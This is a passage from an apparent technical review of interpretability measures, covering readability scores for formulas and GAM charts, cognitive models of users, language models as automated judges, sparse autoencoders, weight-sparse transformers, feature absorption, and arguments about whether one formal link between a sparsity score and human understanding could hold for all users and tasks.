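A length penalty is the same for both expressions, but their fitted scores differ by almost 12 points. Adding another variable with a plus sign lowers the score by only 0.9 points, so 3x₁ + x₂ could gain 13 more variables and still score 65.4. That figure is an extrapolation, because the survey used at most four different variables and the score has no term for the number of different variables a reader has to look up.

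The formula accounts for about half of the variation between the data points. Its target also partly measures how confident people feel, and in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' fraud study, explanations raised confidence without reliably improving decisions.

Virgolin and colleagues then used the score in genetic programming, which repeatedly recombines and alters a population of formulas and keeps those with the best trade-offs between two goals. They ran it on 13 datasets with prediction error as one goal and either the fitted score or plain length as the other. At comparable trade-offs, the fitted score usually led to more accurate formulas than length did. These formulas were often slightly longer but contained fewer sines, exponentials and similar operations.

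Virgolin and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to diversity, since a score with four components lets more kinds of formula survive. The gain is therefore not evidence of readability. They judged the new formulas more readable by inspecting examples themselves, and did not test them on people.

### The effort of reading a chart

People usually read a generalised additive model (GAM) as a set of graphs, with one curve per feature. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much effort these graphs take to read. It divides each curve into visual chunks at its peaks and troughs, so a curve that rises, falls and rises again has three chunks. It can also show a feature with a straight-line effect as a single bar instead of a graph.

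To calibrate the estimate, Abdul and colleagues timed 305 people memorising charts of a model of house prices. In the fitted equation for the logarithm of reading time, each chunk of a curve adds 0.039, each bar 0.048 and each straight line with its own graph 0.071. A bar adds about 1.2 times as much as a chunk. They give this ratio as 0.686, but that figure matches the ratio of a bar to a straight-line graph. The equation explains about a third of the variation in reading time.

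The time added by each chunk is the least certain of these figures. An earlier form of the equation had separate terms for curved graphs and chunks, and it linked more chunks to shorter reading times when the number of curved graphs was fixed. Abdul and colleagues merged the two terms because the charts had nearly the same number of chunks per curve. Their data support the claim that more curved graphs take longer to memorise, but not the claim that smoothing a wiggly curve saves time.

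The COGAM method drops the least informative features, shows the features with the most linear effects as bars, and fits curves to the rest with a penalty on wiggliness. It repeats this for many combinations of these choices and records the accuracy and estimated load of each. A designer can choose a model that is nearly as accurate as the full GAM but takes less effort to read.

In the main study, Abdul and colleagues compared one such model with a full GAM and a sparse linear model. The 398 participants memorised a chart, reproduced parts of it from memory, and then answered "what if" questions with the chart in view.

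| | Sparse linear model | COGAM | Full GAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to memorise | shorter | shorter | longer |
| Recall | better | better | worse |
| "What if" questions | worst | intermediate | best |

Reducing the estimated load helped people read and remember the model but made it harder for them to work out how a change in a feature would affect the price. Some participants explained that with bars they had to do the multiplication themselves, whereas they could read changes off a curve. The participants were unusually good at reading graphs, since only about a fifth of those who attempted the study passed the entry test.

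Peaks and troughs do seem to affect how hard a curve feels. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people to rate the mental effort of unlabelled curves from 1 to 9. For a curve with k peaks and troughs, they obtained

effort = 1.724 + 1.377 · ln(1 + k).

A monotone curve has k = 0 and an estimated effort of 1.7. The first change of direction adds 0.95, while the twelfth adds only 0.11. A penalty based on this formula would therefore favour monotone curves. This preference would come from ratings by people who could see the whole curve, unlike participants in most function-learning experiments. The penalty would also treat a straight line and an irregular staircase as equally easy if both only rise.

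The formula explains 86% of the variation in ratings, but each rating is an average over at least 12 people. When individuals chose the harder of two curves, the formula's prediction matched their choice 75% of the time, differed from it 16% of the time and was a tie in the remaining cases. Kruschel and colleagues suggest that developers use the formula to adjust models during training. A preliminary analysis found that more people misread values from curves with higher predicted effort, which is some evidence that the ratings reflect more than taste.

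### Simulating how people reason

A cognitive load score does not explain why a reader gives a wrong answer. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) built a cognitive model of people predicting an AI system's decision from five features and an explanation. The explanation lists either unsigned importance scores or attributions, whose signs show which decision each feature supports.

The researchers first asked 20 students to think aloud. Some always watched the same few features, while others looked at the features the explanation marked as important in that case and recalled similar cases. Others added up the evidence for each decision. A few misread importance scores as feature values. CoAX has a small program for each of these strategies.

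The strategies that rely on memory give each past case a weight of e^(−αd)/√t, where d is its distance from the new case, t is the time since the person saw it and α is a sensitivity that varies between people. The model drops cases that are too old. Suppose a user remembers a refusal and an approval that are equally similar to a new applicant's case, but saw the approval four times as long ago. The approval has half the refusal's weight, so the model predicts that the user will say "refused" with probability 1/(1 + ½), or 67%. For someone who sees signed attributions, CoAX adds them up and converts the total into a probability.

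Rawshan and colleagues fitted CoAX to the answers of 335 online participants and compared it with three conventional machine learning models that learned from the same practice cases. The table shows the typical probability that each model gave to a person's actual answer, calculated from the model's average fit. It also shows the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises adjustable parameters. Lower BIC values are better.

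| What people saw | CoAX, probability | Best conventional model, probability | CoAX, BIC | Best conventional model, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 63% | 56% | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| Importance without signs | 68% | 55% | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Signed attributions | 73% | 65% | 25.7 | 21.3 |

CoAX fits better in every row before the penalty for parameters. After the penalty, its advantage is small in two rows and it fits worse for signed attributions, although Rawshan and colleagues mark it as the best there too in their table. At the group level, the accuracy of simulated participants correlated at 0.988 with that of real ones. But the simulation's parameters and mix of strategies came from those same people, so the figure does not show how well CoAX would predict new users.

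The researchers also ran virtual experiments with up to nine features. Without explanations, simulated users did worse as the number of features grew, but with signed attributions they did better. This conflicts with the usual argument for short explanations. But it may result from assuming that users add up every attribution, when the students often looked only at the largest bars. Rawshan and colleagues present such results as hypotheses to test with people. They also propose training explanation methods on CoAX's simulated decisions, which would make the cognitive model part of a regulariser, but they have not yet done so.

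### Language models as readers

Language models can answer far more questions than any group of participants. *ConSim* (2025) uses them to compare explanations that describe a model in terms of concepts. It presents the results as an approximation that can motivate studies with people but not replace them.

In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), the intended user is a language model. A program prints a fitted model as text, and the language model answers numerical questions from that text alone, such as what the output will be for a given input. The interpretability score is the share of correct answers. The search for better models uses 43 tests, and another 157 check that the text describes the model instead of only containing answers to the known questions. These extra tests do not check whether people can use the text as well as a language model can. A text with twenty precise weights might suit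 a language model but be too difficult for the people who struggled with Slack and colleagues' five-feature regressions.

Language models may also do well without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) repeated ConSim's procedure with different models. In tests without anonymisation, scores with concept explanations overlapped strongly with scores without any explanation. Changing the test format also raised scores significantly for eight of ten prompt types. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* points out that tests with human participants assume they cannot predict the AI's decisions from domain knowledge or visual intuition. This assumption is harder to satisfy with language models because they have a great deal of prior knowledge about any familiar topic.

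The obvious control is to subtract the score obtained without explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one simulator with explanations and another without them, and counts only the difference in accuracy. If the simulators scored 80% and 78%, the explanations would score 2 points. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) includes a similar control for the automated scoring of features inside networks. It trains a scorer with the explanation left blank.

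### What happens when a search optimises the score

A search selects models with good scores, including those that scored well by luck. Suppose people take equally long on average to use each of ten trees, and each measured time has a standard error of 2 seconds. The shortest measured time will still be about 3 seconds below the average. Testing the chosen tree again on new people would expose this error, but it adds to the cost.

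Virgolin and colleagues' scoring formula can give a higher score to an expression that is no easier to read, and more data would not fix this. It penalises a function directly inside another, so writing sin(cos(x₁ + x₂)) as sin(cos(x₁ + x₂) + 0) removes the nesting and raises the score from 65.3 to 68.9. Genetic programming often produces redundant terms like this zero. When Virgolin and colleagues simplified the final formulas for three datasets, the scores improved by 8% on average, although simplification does not change what a formula computes.

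A search can also use functions that the original measurements did not cover. The survey included sines, cosines, roots and powers, but the search also used logarithms and exponentials. They carried the same 3.4-point penalty, although no participant had answered a question about either. An engineer who uses logarithms every day might find them easier than sines, and an applicant checking a loan decision might find both impossible to understand.

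Rawshan and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once it becomes a target. CoAX measures how well people predict an AI system's output, and an explanation can improve their predictions just by revealing that output. Signed attributions nearly do this, because their sum indicates the decision. After practising with explanations, participants predicted better even when no explanation was shown, so they had learned something about the system. An explanation trained only to make outputs predictable might not have the same effect.

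One safeguard is to fit the score on one task and test the resulting model on another. Abdul and colleagues calibrated their measure of cognitive load on a memorising task, then asked people "what if" questions, and so found out what they had lost by simplifying their charts. Nofshin and colleagues' approach carries less risk because they used simulated users only to decide which experiments to run with people.

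An interpretability score averaged over users may not suit any one of them. *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (2021) instead fits the score to one person during the search for a formula. The person answers simple queries with a click, and each answer updates the estimate of what that person finds interpretable, which the search uses immediately. The score doesn't have to transfer from one user to another, but every new user has to answer queries. A lender would also have to decide whose score to use when the loan officer, the applicant and the auditor all need to read the same card.

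## Sparsity in language and vision networks

A large neural network can't be read neuron by neuron the way a loan scorecard can be read entry by entry, because a single neuron in a language model typically responds to many unrelated inputs. Researchers therefore use sparsity to look for parts of these networks that each have one meaning.

### Rewriting activity as a few features

When a network processes a word or a patch of an image, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. If only a few concepts apply to any one input, it may be possible to recover them by rewriting the activations as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to do this. For activations x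 it computes

h = ReLU(W_E·x + b_E) and x̂ = W_D·h + b_D.

Each entry of h gives the activity of one feature, which in this literature means a learned component and not an input variable. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The SAE then tries to rebuild x by adding up a fixed direction for each active feature, and x̂ is the result. Training chooses the matrices W and offsets b to

minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σⱼ |hⱼ|, averaged over many inputs.

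Some sparse autoencoders (SAEs) apply the lasso's penalty to the activity on each input rather than to a model's weights. A TopK SAE instead keeps the K largest activities and sets the rest to zero. For example, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the 384 activations for each image patch in a small vision network as 3,840 features, at most 38 of them active.

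Autoencoders with sparsity penalties predate this use. *Representation Learning* (2012) describes them as a way to restrict the capacity of layers that researchers stacked into deep networks.

### Three places to count

"Sparse" is as ambiguous for these networks as it is for scorecards and trees.

| What is sparse | What someone counts | What it limits for a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Activity per input | features active on one input | the length of an explanation of one case |
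| Activity per feature | share of inputs on which one feature is active | how many cases a description of the feature must cover |
| Weights | non-zero connections between units | how many connections someone has to trace |

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for low-level Local Image Descriptors* (2013) uses the term population sparsity when few features are active on each input, and lifetime sparsity when each feature is active on few inputs. Its penalty encourages lifetime sparsity and is meant to produce population sparsity as well, but neither guarantees the other. If each of 100 features is active on 5% of inputs, all 100 could be active on the same 5%. If exactly one feature is active on each input, it could be the same feature every time.

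Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, justify sparsity per input by "cognitive accessibility". They argue that nobody could use an explanation with a thousand terms, even if every feature matched exactly one concept. This is the familiar argument that an explanation should contain few items, and they adopt it as a requirement without testing it on people. They also found that in 17 of 18 groups of SAEs for the language model GPT-2 small, the sparser SAEs concentrated more of the total activity in a few dominant features. Across the SAEs they studied, such features were harder to interpret and more often near-copies of one another. They leave open whether stronger sparsity separates concepts or mostly suppresses the minor features.

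### A language model in the reader's place

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to examine one by one, so researchers automate the interpretation. They give a language model passages on which a feature is most active, and it generates a short description, such as "words for loud sounds". Given only this description, the same model or a second one predicts on which new passages the feature is active. The share of correct predictions is the automated interpretability score.

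The user U is now a language model, and the task T is to predict when one part of the network is active, which is much narrower than predicting the network's output. The three links that Doshi-Velez and Kim found missing, between sparsity, human understanding and practical use, are therefore missing here too. Another link is needed between the automated judge's score and what a person would understand.

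### Networks trained to be sparse

The clearest evidence that sparsity raises the judge's score comes from a network that is sparse from the start. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models on simple children's stories. In the sparse model, only the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main block pass on their activity for any one word. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons from each model, then classified 20 new passages per neuron, half of which activated it.

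| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score (guessing gives 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | none | 0.565 |
| Dense, predicts text as well as the sparse model | 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The last two rows differ only in the limit on activity, and their 95% intervals don't overlap (0.61 to 0.72 and 0.82 to 0.91), so the limit itself raised the score. However, a dense model with an eighth of the neurons predicts text equally well. Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons themselves and found a specific concept for each, but they had no outside participants.

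Researchers can also use this network to test SAEs, because its active parts are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of a layer, giving it the correct number of features and the correct limit of eight active at a time. On average, the closest SAE feature to each true neuron had a cosine similarity of only 0.465 with it, where 1 would mean the same direction. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. Even with the correct sparsity, an SAE can describe a layer's activity in terms that differ considerably from the layer's own parts. The features can also change between training runs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on GPT-2, runs of one SAE type shared 11% of their 50 most important features, and 98% after a change to the sparsity penalty.

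In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI limited the weights instead. They trained models to predict Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that could do the task to a fixed standard. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. One circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and a later step copies that distinction to the end of the string.

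Gao and colleagues write that circuit size "is only a proxy for interpretability". They checked the proxy by working through three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, for tasks they had picked because they looked simple. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so the researchers do not expect to build leading models this way.

A follow-up by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights have a describable purpose. A language model wrote a short program specifying when a weight matters, which could apply to no more than half of all positions. Passing the test required that switching the weight on only where the program applied restore at least 75% of what the network lost without the weight, and that switching it on only at the other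 positions restore at most 25%.

| Network | Passed on the text used to write the program | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python code | 37% | 15% |
| Weight-sparse, simple stories | 21% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text | 12% | 0.4% |

The two networks trained on simple stories differ in design only by the sparsity constraint, so they give the fairest comparison. A computer can run the program and measure its effect, so no language model judges the result. Most non-zero weights failed even in the sparse networks. The dense networks would have looked far more interpretable than they are if they had been tested only on the original text.

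### How far to trust the judge

A judge's score should not depend much on arbitrary details of the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied four such details: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of each description. Together, these accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did on all four scoring methods tested. On one method, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation for the smaller of two language models.

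Scores for individual features were the least stable. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance, except on the method that was unreliable in most other ways. A researcher who picks out "the most interpretable features" by score may therefore be picking mostly by luck. Averages were steadier. On the method closest to Korznikov and colleagues' test, the smaller model's average score ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections of text. The gap of 0.2 between the sparse and dense models is much larger than that range, so it is unlikely to be an accident of sampling.

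A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing. In a common test called fuzzing, a language model sees a passage with some words marked and judges whether the marked words fit a feature's description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* examined stored tests of 500 random GPT-2 small features. The passages were 17 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and in 91% of those where the feature was active, its activity peaked on the middle token. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over active and inactive passages, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the descriptions. The stored tests do not record which tokens were marked, so the paper reconstructed the marks from the software.

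That means a high score on such a test is no evidence of a good description unless the judge beats every rule of this kind. It does not prove that the judges used the shortcut, and they rarely followed the middle token in the few cases, 16 per judge, where it pointed to the wrong answer. In another kind of test, called simulation, the judge predicts how active the feature is on each token. The paper's simulation test used passages cut from natural text at random points, so that the middle position gave no clue. One judge's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activity when it read the right descriptions and 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled, so descriptions can carry real information. The same judge's simulation scores were higher on the stored passages for 44 of 49 features, although those passages also differed in length and content.

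### When the penalty rewards a misleading feature

The sparsity penalty itself causes a fault that even a perfect judge would have trouble with. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls it feature absorption. Suppose a network represents two facts about a word, that it starts with S and that it is the word "short". The second fact implies the first. An SAE with two features can represent both facts in two ways.

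| | Activity on "sun" | Activity on "short" | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest version: feature 1 means "starts with S", feature 2 means "short" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 3 |
| Absorbed version: feature 2 means "short" and "starts with S" together | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 2 |

Both versions rebuild the activations perfectly, so the penalty decides between them, and it favours the absorbed one. In general, let p₁₀ be the share of words that start with S but are not "short", and p₁₁ the share that are "short". If δ measures absorption from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), the average penalty before multiplying by λ is

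p₁₁ · (2 − δ) + p₁₀,

which falls steadily as δ rises. In Chanin and colleagues' simulation, p₁₀ was 0.20 and p₁₁ was 0.05, so the penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

Someone who looks at the words that activate feature 1 will see "sun", "sea" and "salt" and conclude that it detects words starting with S. The list gives no hint that feature 1 is inactive on "short". The SAE's weights do hint at this exception, because those that determine when feature 1 is active subtract the "short" direction, while the direction that feature 1 adds to the reconstructed activations does not contain it. Chanin and colleagues suggest that this mismatch might help to detect absorption, though it could also have other causes. An automated judge that sees only passages would hardly detect the exception. With these frequencies, feature 1 is inactive on 80% of words, and "short" makes up about 6% of those. In a test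 with ten active and ten inactive words, a judge that applied "starts with S" perfectly would still be right about 97% of the time.

Chanin and colleagues found this case in an SAE for Google's language model Gemma 2. One feature seemed to detect words starting with S but failed on "short", and experiments showed that the feature for "short" carried the first-letter information instead. Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, and was more common in those that were sparser or had more features. It matters most when a feature must catch every case, such as when an auditor uses one to flag every sign of bias.

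Structured sparsity has been suggested as a possible remedy. A rule like strong hierarchy could let the feature for "short" be active only when the feature for S is also active. But someone would have to know the hierarchy beforehand, and the SAE could satisfy the rule by keeping the S feature barely active.

A penalty that is too strong can also erase the specific features and keep only the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when this happens in a simplified setting. Suppose that apple, banana and pear share a "fruit" component, and that each also has a component of its own with squared length α². If k fruits appear together and each active feature costs λ, separate features rebuild the activations exactly at a cost of λk. A single fruit feature costs λ but leaves an error of α²k. It is the cheaper choice when

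λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1).

For three fruits and α² = 1, the threshold is λ = 1.5. Separate features have the lower loss at λ = 1 (3 versus 4), and the single fruit feature has the lower loss at λ = 2 (5 versus 6). In tests on artificial data, SAEs switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. Whether a reader sees "fruit" or three kinds of fruit therefore depends on λ, although different readers might need different answers.

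### Labels and judgements from people

Researchers can use photographs labelled by people to check interpretability without a language model as judge. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched SAE features from two vision networks to labelled attributes, such as a bird's striped belly, and allowed several features to match one attribute. They then made pairs of images that differed in a single attribute and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as expected.

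Larger SAEs matched the labels better but tended to respond less correctly when an attribute changed. The better match may partly be luck, because more features produce more chance matches, and even untrained SAEs scored higher as they grew. Klotz and colleagues recommend a moderate size. Their result fits the finding that absorption increases with the number of features, though they did not show that absorption was the cause. The labels record what people see in the pictures, so matching them does not test whether people can make sense of the features.

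Colin and colleagues did test that, with 13,400 responses from 377 people. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature, with the active regions highlighted. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The features came from six vision networks. Two were trained on labelled images, and the other four were foundation models, which are trained on very large collections without such labels.

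| Network | Type | Locating the feature (chance is 50) | Confidence in the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | labelled images | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | foundation model | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | foundation model | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | foundation model | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | foundation model | 71 | 3.68 |

People can therefore do a version of the automated judge's task well above chance. As in earlier studies of explanations, their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, since they were most confident about the network whose features they located worst.

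Every SAE had the same limit of 38 active features, so the number of active features cannot explain why people did 15 points better with one network than with another. A different kind of sparsity may explain it, namely how far a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measured this with a rescaled version of the L1/L2 ratio that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues applied to fraud explanations. Networks with more concentrated features ranked higher on locating (rank correlation 0.91) and on how well the descriptions fitted the images (0.99). With only six networks, this is a promising hypothesis but not yet a rule for training. The study also did not vary the limit of 38, so it cannot show whether fewer active features would help people.

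Tests with people can contain shortcuts too. In an older design, participants used example images to choose which of two new images would activate a neuron. When Colin and colleagues replaced the most informative examples with nearly uninformative ones, participants should have been right half the time, but they were right 60% of the time for one network and 54% for another. They could apparently rule out an answer without understanding the neuron. The two networks swapped places in the ranking when measured against these baselines.

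### Steering a model and finding its faults

SAE features can be used to steer a language model's text towards a concept, by adding the matching feature's direction to the activations as the model writes. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They compared each SAE's automated interpretability score with a steering score, based on a language model's ratings of whether the text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

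The rank correlation was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest (0.54) among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per input, and disappeared in those with 520 or more. Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's certainty about the next word. This improved steering by about half over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. Noise in the two automated scores could hide part of a real relationship. But steering requires features that influence what the model writes, and a feature that is easy to describe may have little influence.

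Readable parts were more useful for finding faults. One circuit that Gao and colleagues analysed determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. Because the circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, they predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

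This resembles how Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found their strange apartment by reading a model's weights, because in both cases researchers with plenty of time found the fault. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and suggest that people may need automated interpretability to make sense of them, in which case a language model would again do the interpreting.

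## Whether one formal link could cover all users and tasks

If a language model reads circuits on people's behalf, it becomes the user in the formal link, and a link that researchers tested with loan officers may not hold for the model. A single link for all users and tasks would avoid this problem. Researchers and philosophers have given several reasons to think that no such link exists, although some of them rule out less than they appear to.

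### What the link would assert

A formal link of the type "if Ω(f) ≤ t, then P(f; U, T) ≥ p" guarantees that user U reaches a minimum performance on task T. Someone who uses a regulariser to choose between models also relies on a comparison. For any two models f and g in some class,

if Ω(f) ≤ Ω(g), then P(f; U, T) ≥ P(g; U, T).

This claim is strong because it implies that a loan officer who gets 90% of scores right with one eight-feature card will get at least 90% right with every other card of up to eight features, including one whose points are awkward fractions. Versions of the claim also differ in how many users and tasks they cover.

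| Link | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | one regulariser orders the models correctly for every user and every task | a single reversal, for any user on any task |
| Indexed by user and task | the regulariser chosen for this user and this task orders the models correctly | a reversal for that user on that task |
| Statistical | models with better values do better on average, or more often than not, across a stated population | an average in the wrong direction in a large enough sample |

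Most existing evidence supports at most a statistical link. Lage and colleagues' estimate of about one second per extra line is an average over many people and rule sets, so some people may read a longer set faster than a shorter one.

### Two tasks that rank two models differently

If a user does better with model A than with model B on one task, but better with B on another, then no universal link can hold for a class that contains both models. Since Ω(A) and Ω(B) are numbers, either Ω(A) ≤ Ω(B) or Ω(B) ≤ Ω(A). If Ω(A) ≤ Ω(B), the link implies that the user does at least as well with A on the second task, and if Ω(B) ≤ Ω(A), it implies that the user does at least as well with B on the first. Both implications are false. The same proof works when two users differ in this way on the same task.

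Such reversals have occurred in experiments. In Abdul and colleagues' study, participants remembered a sparse linear model better than a full GAM, but answered "what if" questions better with the full GAM. The proof also applies to explanations of a single model. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, people answered 69% of "what if" questions correctly with LIME and 41% with SHAP, but when they looked for a fault in the training data, the figures were 48% with LIME and 67% with SHAP.

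The score could take the user and task as arguments. Ω(f; U, T) could then favour A on one task and B on the other without contradiction. Such an indexed link is informative only if someone can compute the score from the model and a description of the user and task, before testing anyone on that model. Otherwise, anyone could define Ω(f; U, T) as −P(f; U, T), and the link would hold for every user and task by definition. Each value would then require an experiment with people, as with Lage and colleagues' prior based on response times. Doshi-Velez and Kim's matrix of tasks and methods might have supplied a formula for computing the score without such experiments.

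Another option is to replace the single score with several, such as the number of features and the depth of a tree, and to predict better performance only when one model is at least as good as the other on all of them. The proof then fails, because two models can each be better on a different score. However, the link makes no prediction for such pairs, and choosing between them still requires task-dependent weights for the scores.

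A statistical link can hold on average even if it reverses for some tasks, but its direction depends on the mix of tasks. By Chen and colleagues' figures, LIME has a higher average than SHAP if "what if" questions make up more than about 40% of the work; otherwise, SHAP's is higher. A lender and a team of data engineers with different mixes of tasks could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same experiment.

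A minimum accuracy that holds for all users and tasks is also still possible, but it may be useless. With either explanation, people answered at least 41% of the questions correctly on both tasks, yet they answered 49% of the "what if" questions correctly with no explanation.

### A universal definition with a variable user

In their paper on symmetries, Barbiero and colleagues respond to a claim they attribute to Murphy's textbook *Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2023), that there is no universal mathematical definition of interpretability and never will be. The book's acknowledgements list Doshi-Velez and Kim among the people who helped write its sections and chapters, without specifying which parts. Interpretability is the obvious candidate for both, so the claim may come from the two researchers who had asked for formal links six years earlier.

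According to Barbiero and colleagues, the claim that interpretability has no universal definition rests on the premise that interpretability depends on the user and the task. The claim also needs the premise that a universal definition cannot mention the user or the task, which they reject. Three of their four conditions refer to a human user, and the definition has the same form for every user. Many mathematical definitions work this way. For example, the shortest route depends on the map and the start and end points, but one definition of "shortest route" covers every map.

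Kim's position may be compatible with theirs. In the lecture slides *Interpretability for philosophical and skeptical minds*, Kim (2021) noted that philosophers had proposed several general models of explanation, hoping to find the best one, before pragmatic theories appeared. Kim doubted that anyone would find a single best model "without context", but a definition that has a place for the user does include some context.

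The reply works as a point about definitions, but it doesn't answer the empirical question. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that a user can predict a model's outputs if the model is compatible with that user's class of mental models. This apparent formal link takes the class as given. If an officer fails to predict a linear model, a researcher can always say that the officer's class did not include that model, so no result would count against the definition. The claim becomes testable once someone fixes the class in advance, for example by watching the officer use ten cards and then predicting performance on an eleventh. Their comparison with geometry shows the need for such measurement, because mathematicians can develop each geometry consistently, but only measurement can establish which one describes physical space.

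The 2026 definition is also more lenient than Barbiero and colleagues' 2025 definition. The earlier version compares the model with one way of reasoning, whereas the later one requires only that some mental model in the user's class would give the right answers. The officer whose rule ignores income can add whole numbers, and so could use the whole card. The later definition would therefore count the card as fully interpretable for this officer, even though the mental model they actually use still gives some applicants wrong answers.

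Barbiero and colleagues add that their conditions account for differences between tasks as well as users. But the conditions mainly require the user to be able to predict the model's outputs, which may not help with other tasks. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, the people who could best predict the model's prices were no better at correcting a bad price.

### Explanations that fit equally well

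A regulariser may also fail to determine which explanation people get. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that several incompatible explanations can fit the same neural network equally well, even without statistical mistakes. It treats this as a deeper problem than the false findings that methods for explaining networks produce. The paper compares those findings to a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that predicted emotions because it did not correct for the number of tests.

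To state this precisely, the paper requires a researcher to choose the questions q that an explanation should answer, the set of explanations to consider, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The loss of an explanation e is

L(e) = E[ D(true answer to q, answer given by e) ],

averaged over the questions. The problem is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest loss, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore.

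The paper's smallest example can be restated as a lending decision. A system copies an applicant's default record into two fields, A and B, and refuses the loan if either field shows a default. An explanation lists the fields that matter and treats any other field as empty. The table shows how each explanation performs on ordinary cases and on cases where someone has overwritten one field with "default".

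| Explanation | Ordinary cases | A overwritten | B overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither field | wrong for applicants with a default | wrong | wrong |
| A only | right | right | wrong for applicants without a default |
| B only | right | wrong for applicants without a default | right |
| A and B | right | right | right |

Three explanations are perfect on ordinary cases. A sparsity preference, which favours short explanations, eliminates the one with both fields but leaves the other two tied, because any penalty that treats the fields alike gives them equal scores. Once questions about overwritten fields are included, only the eliminated explanation answers every question.

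The example is also a ranking reversal. "A only" and "B only" have the same score, so a universal link would require people to do equally well with both. But however clever or patient they are, people who rely on "A only" will be right about changes to field A and wrong about changes to field B, and people who rely on "B only" will make the opposite mistakes.

The problem also arises outside symmetrical toy cases. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work on small networks in which many incompatible circuits remained after researchers selected for close fit and minimal size. In larger networks, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidate circuits.

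Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more optimistic. They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. This is consistent with the example, where fit is well defined but three explanations fit the model on ordinary cases. Even someone who believes that a network has one true explanation needs questions that distinguish it from the others.

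The argument applies less widely than the proof about rankings, because it covers only explanations extracted from a system too large to read. A loan officer with the card has the complete model and does not need to choose between accounts of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also leaves studies of what people understand out of its framework, so people might still be unable to use the right explanation.

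### Setting the constraint in each domain

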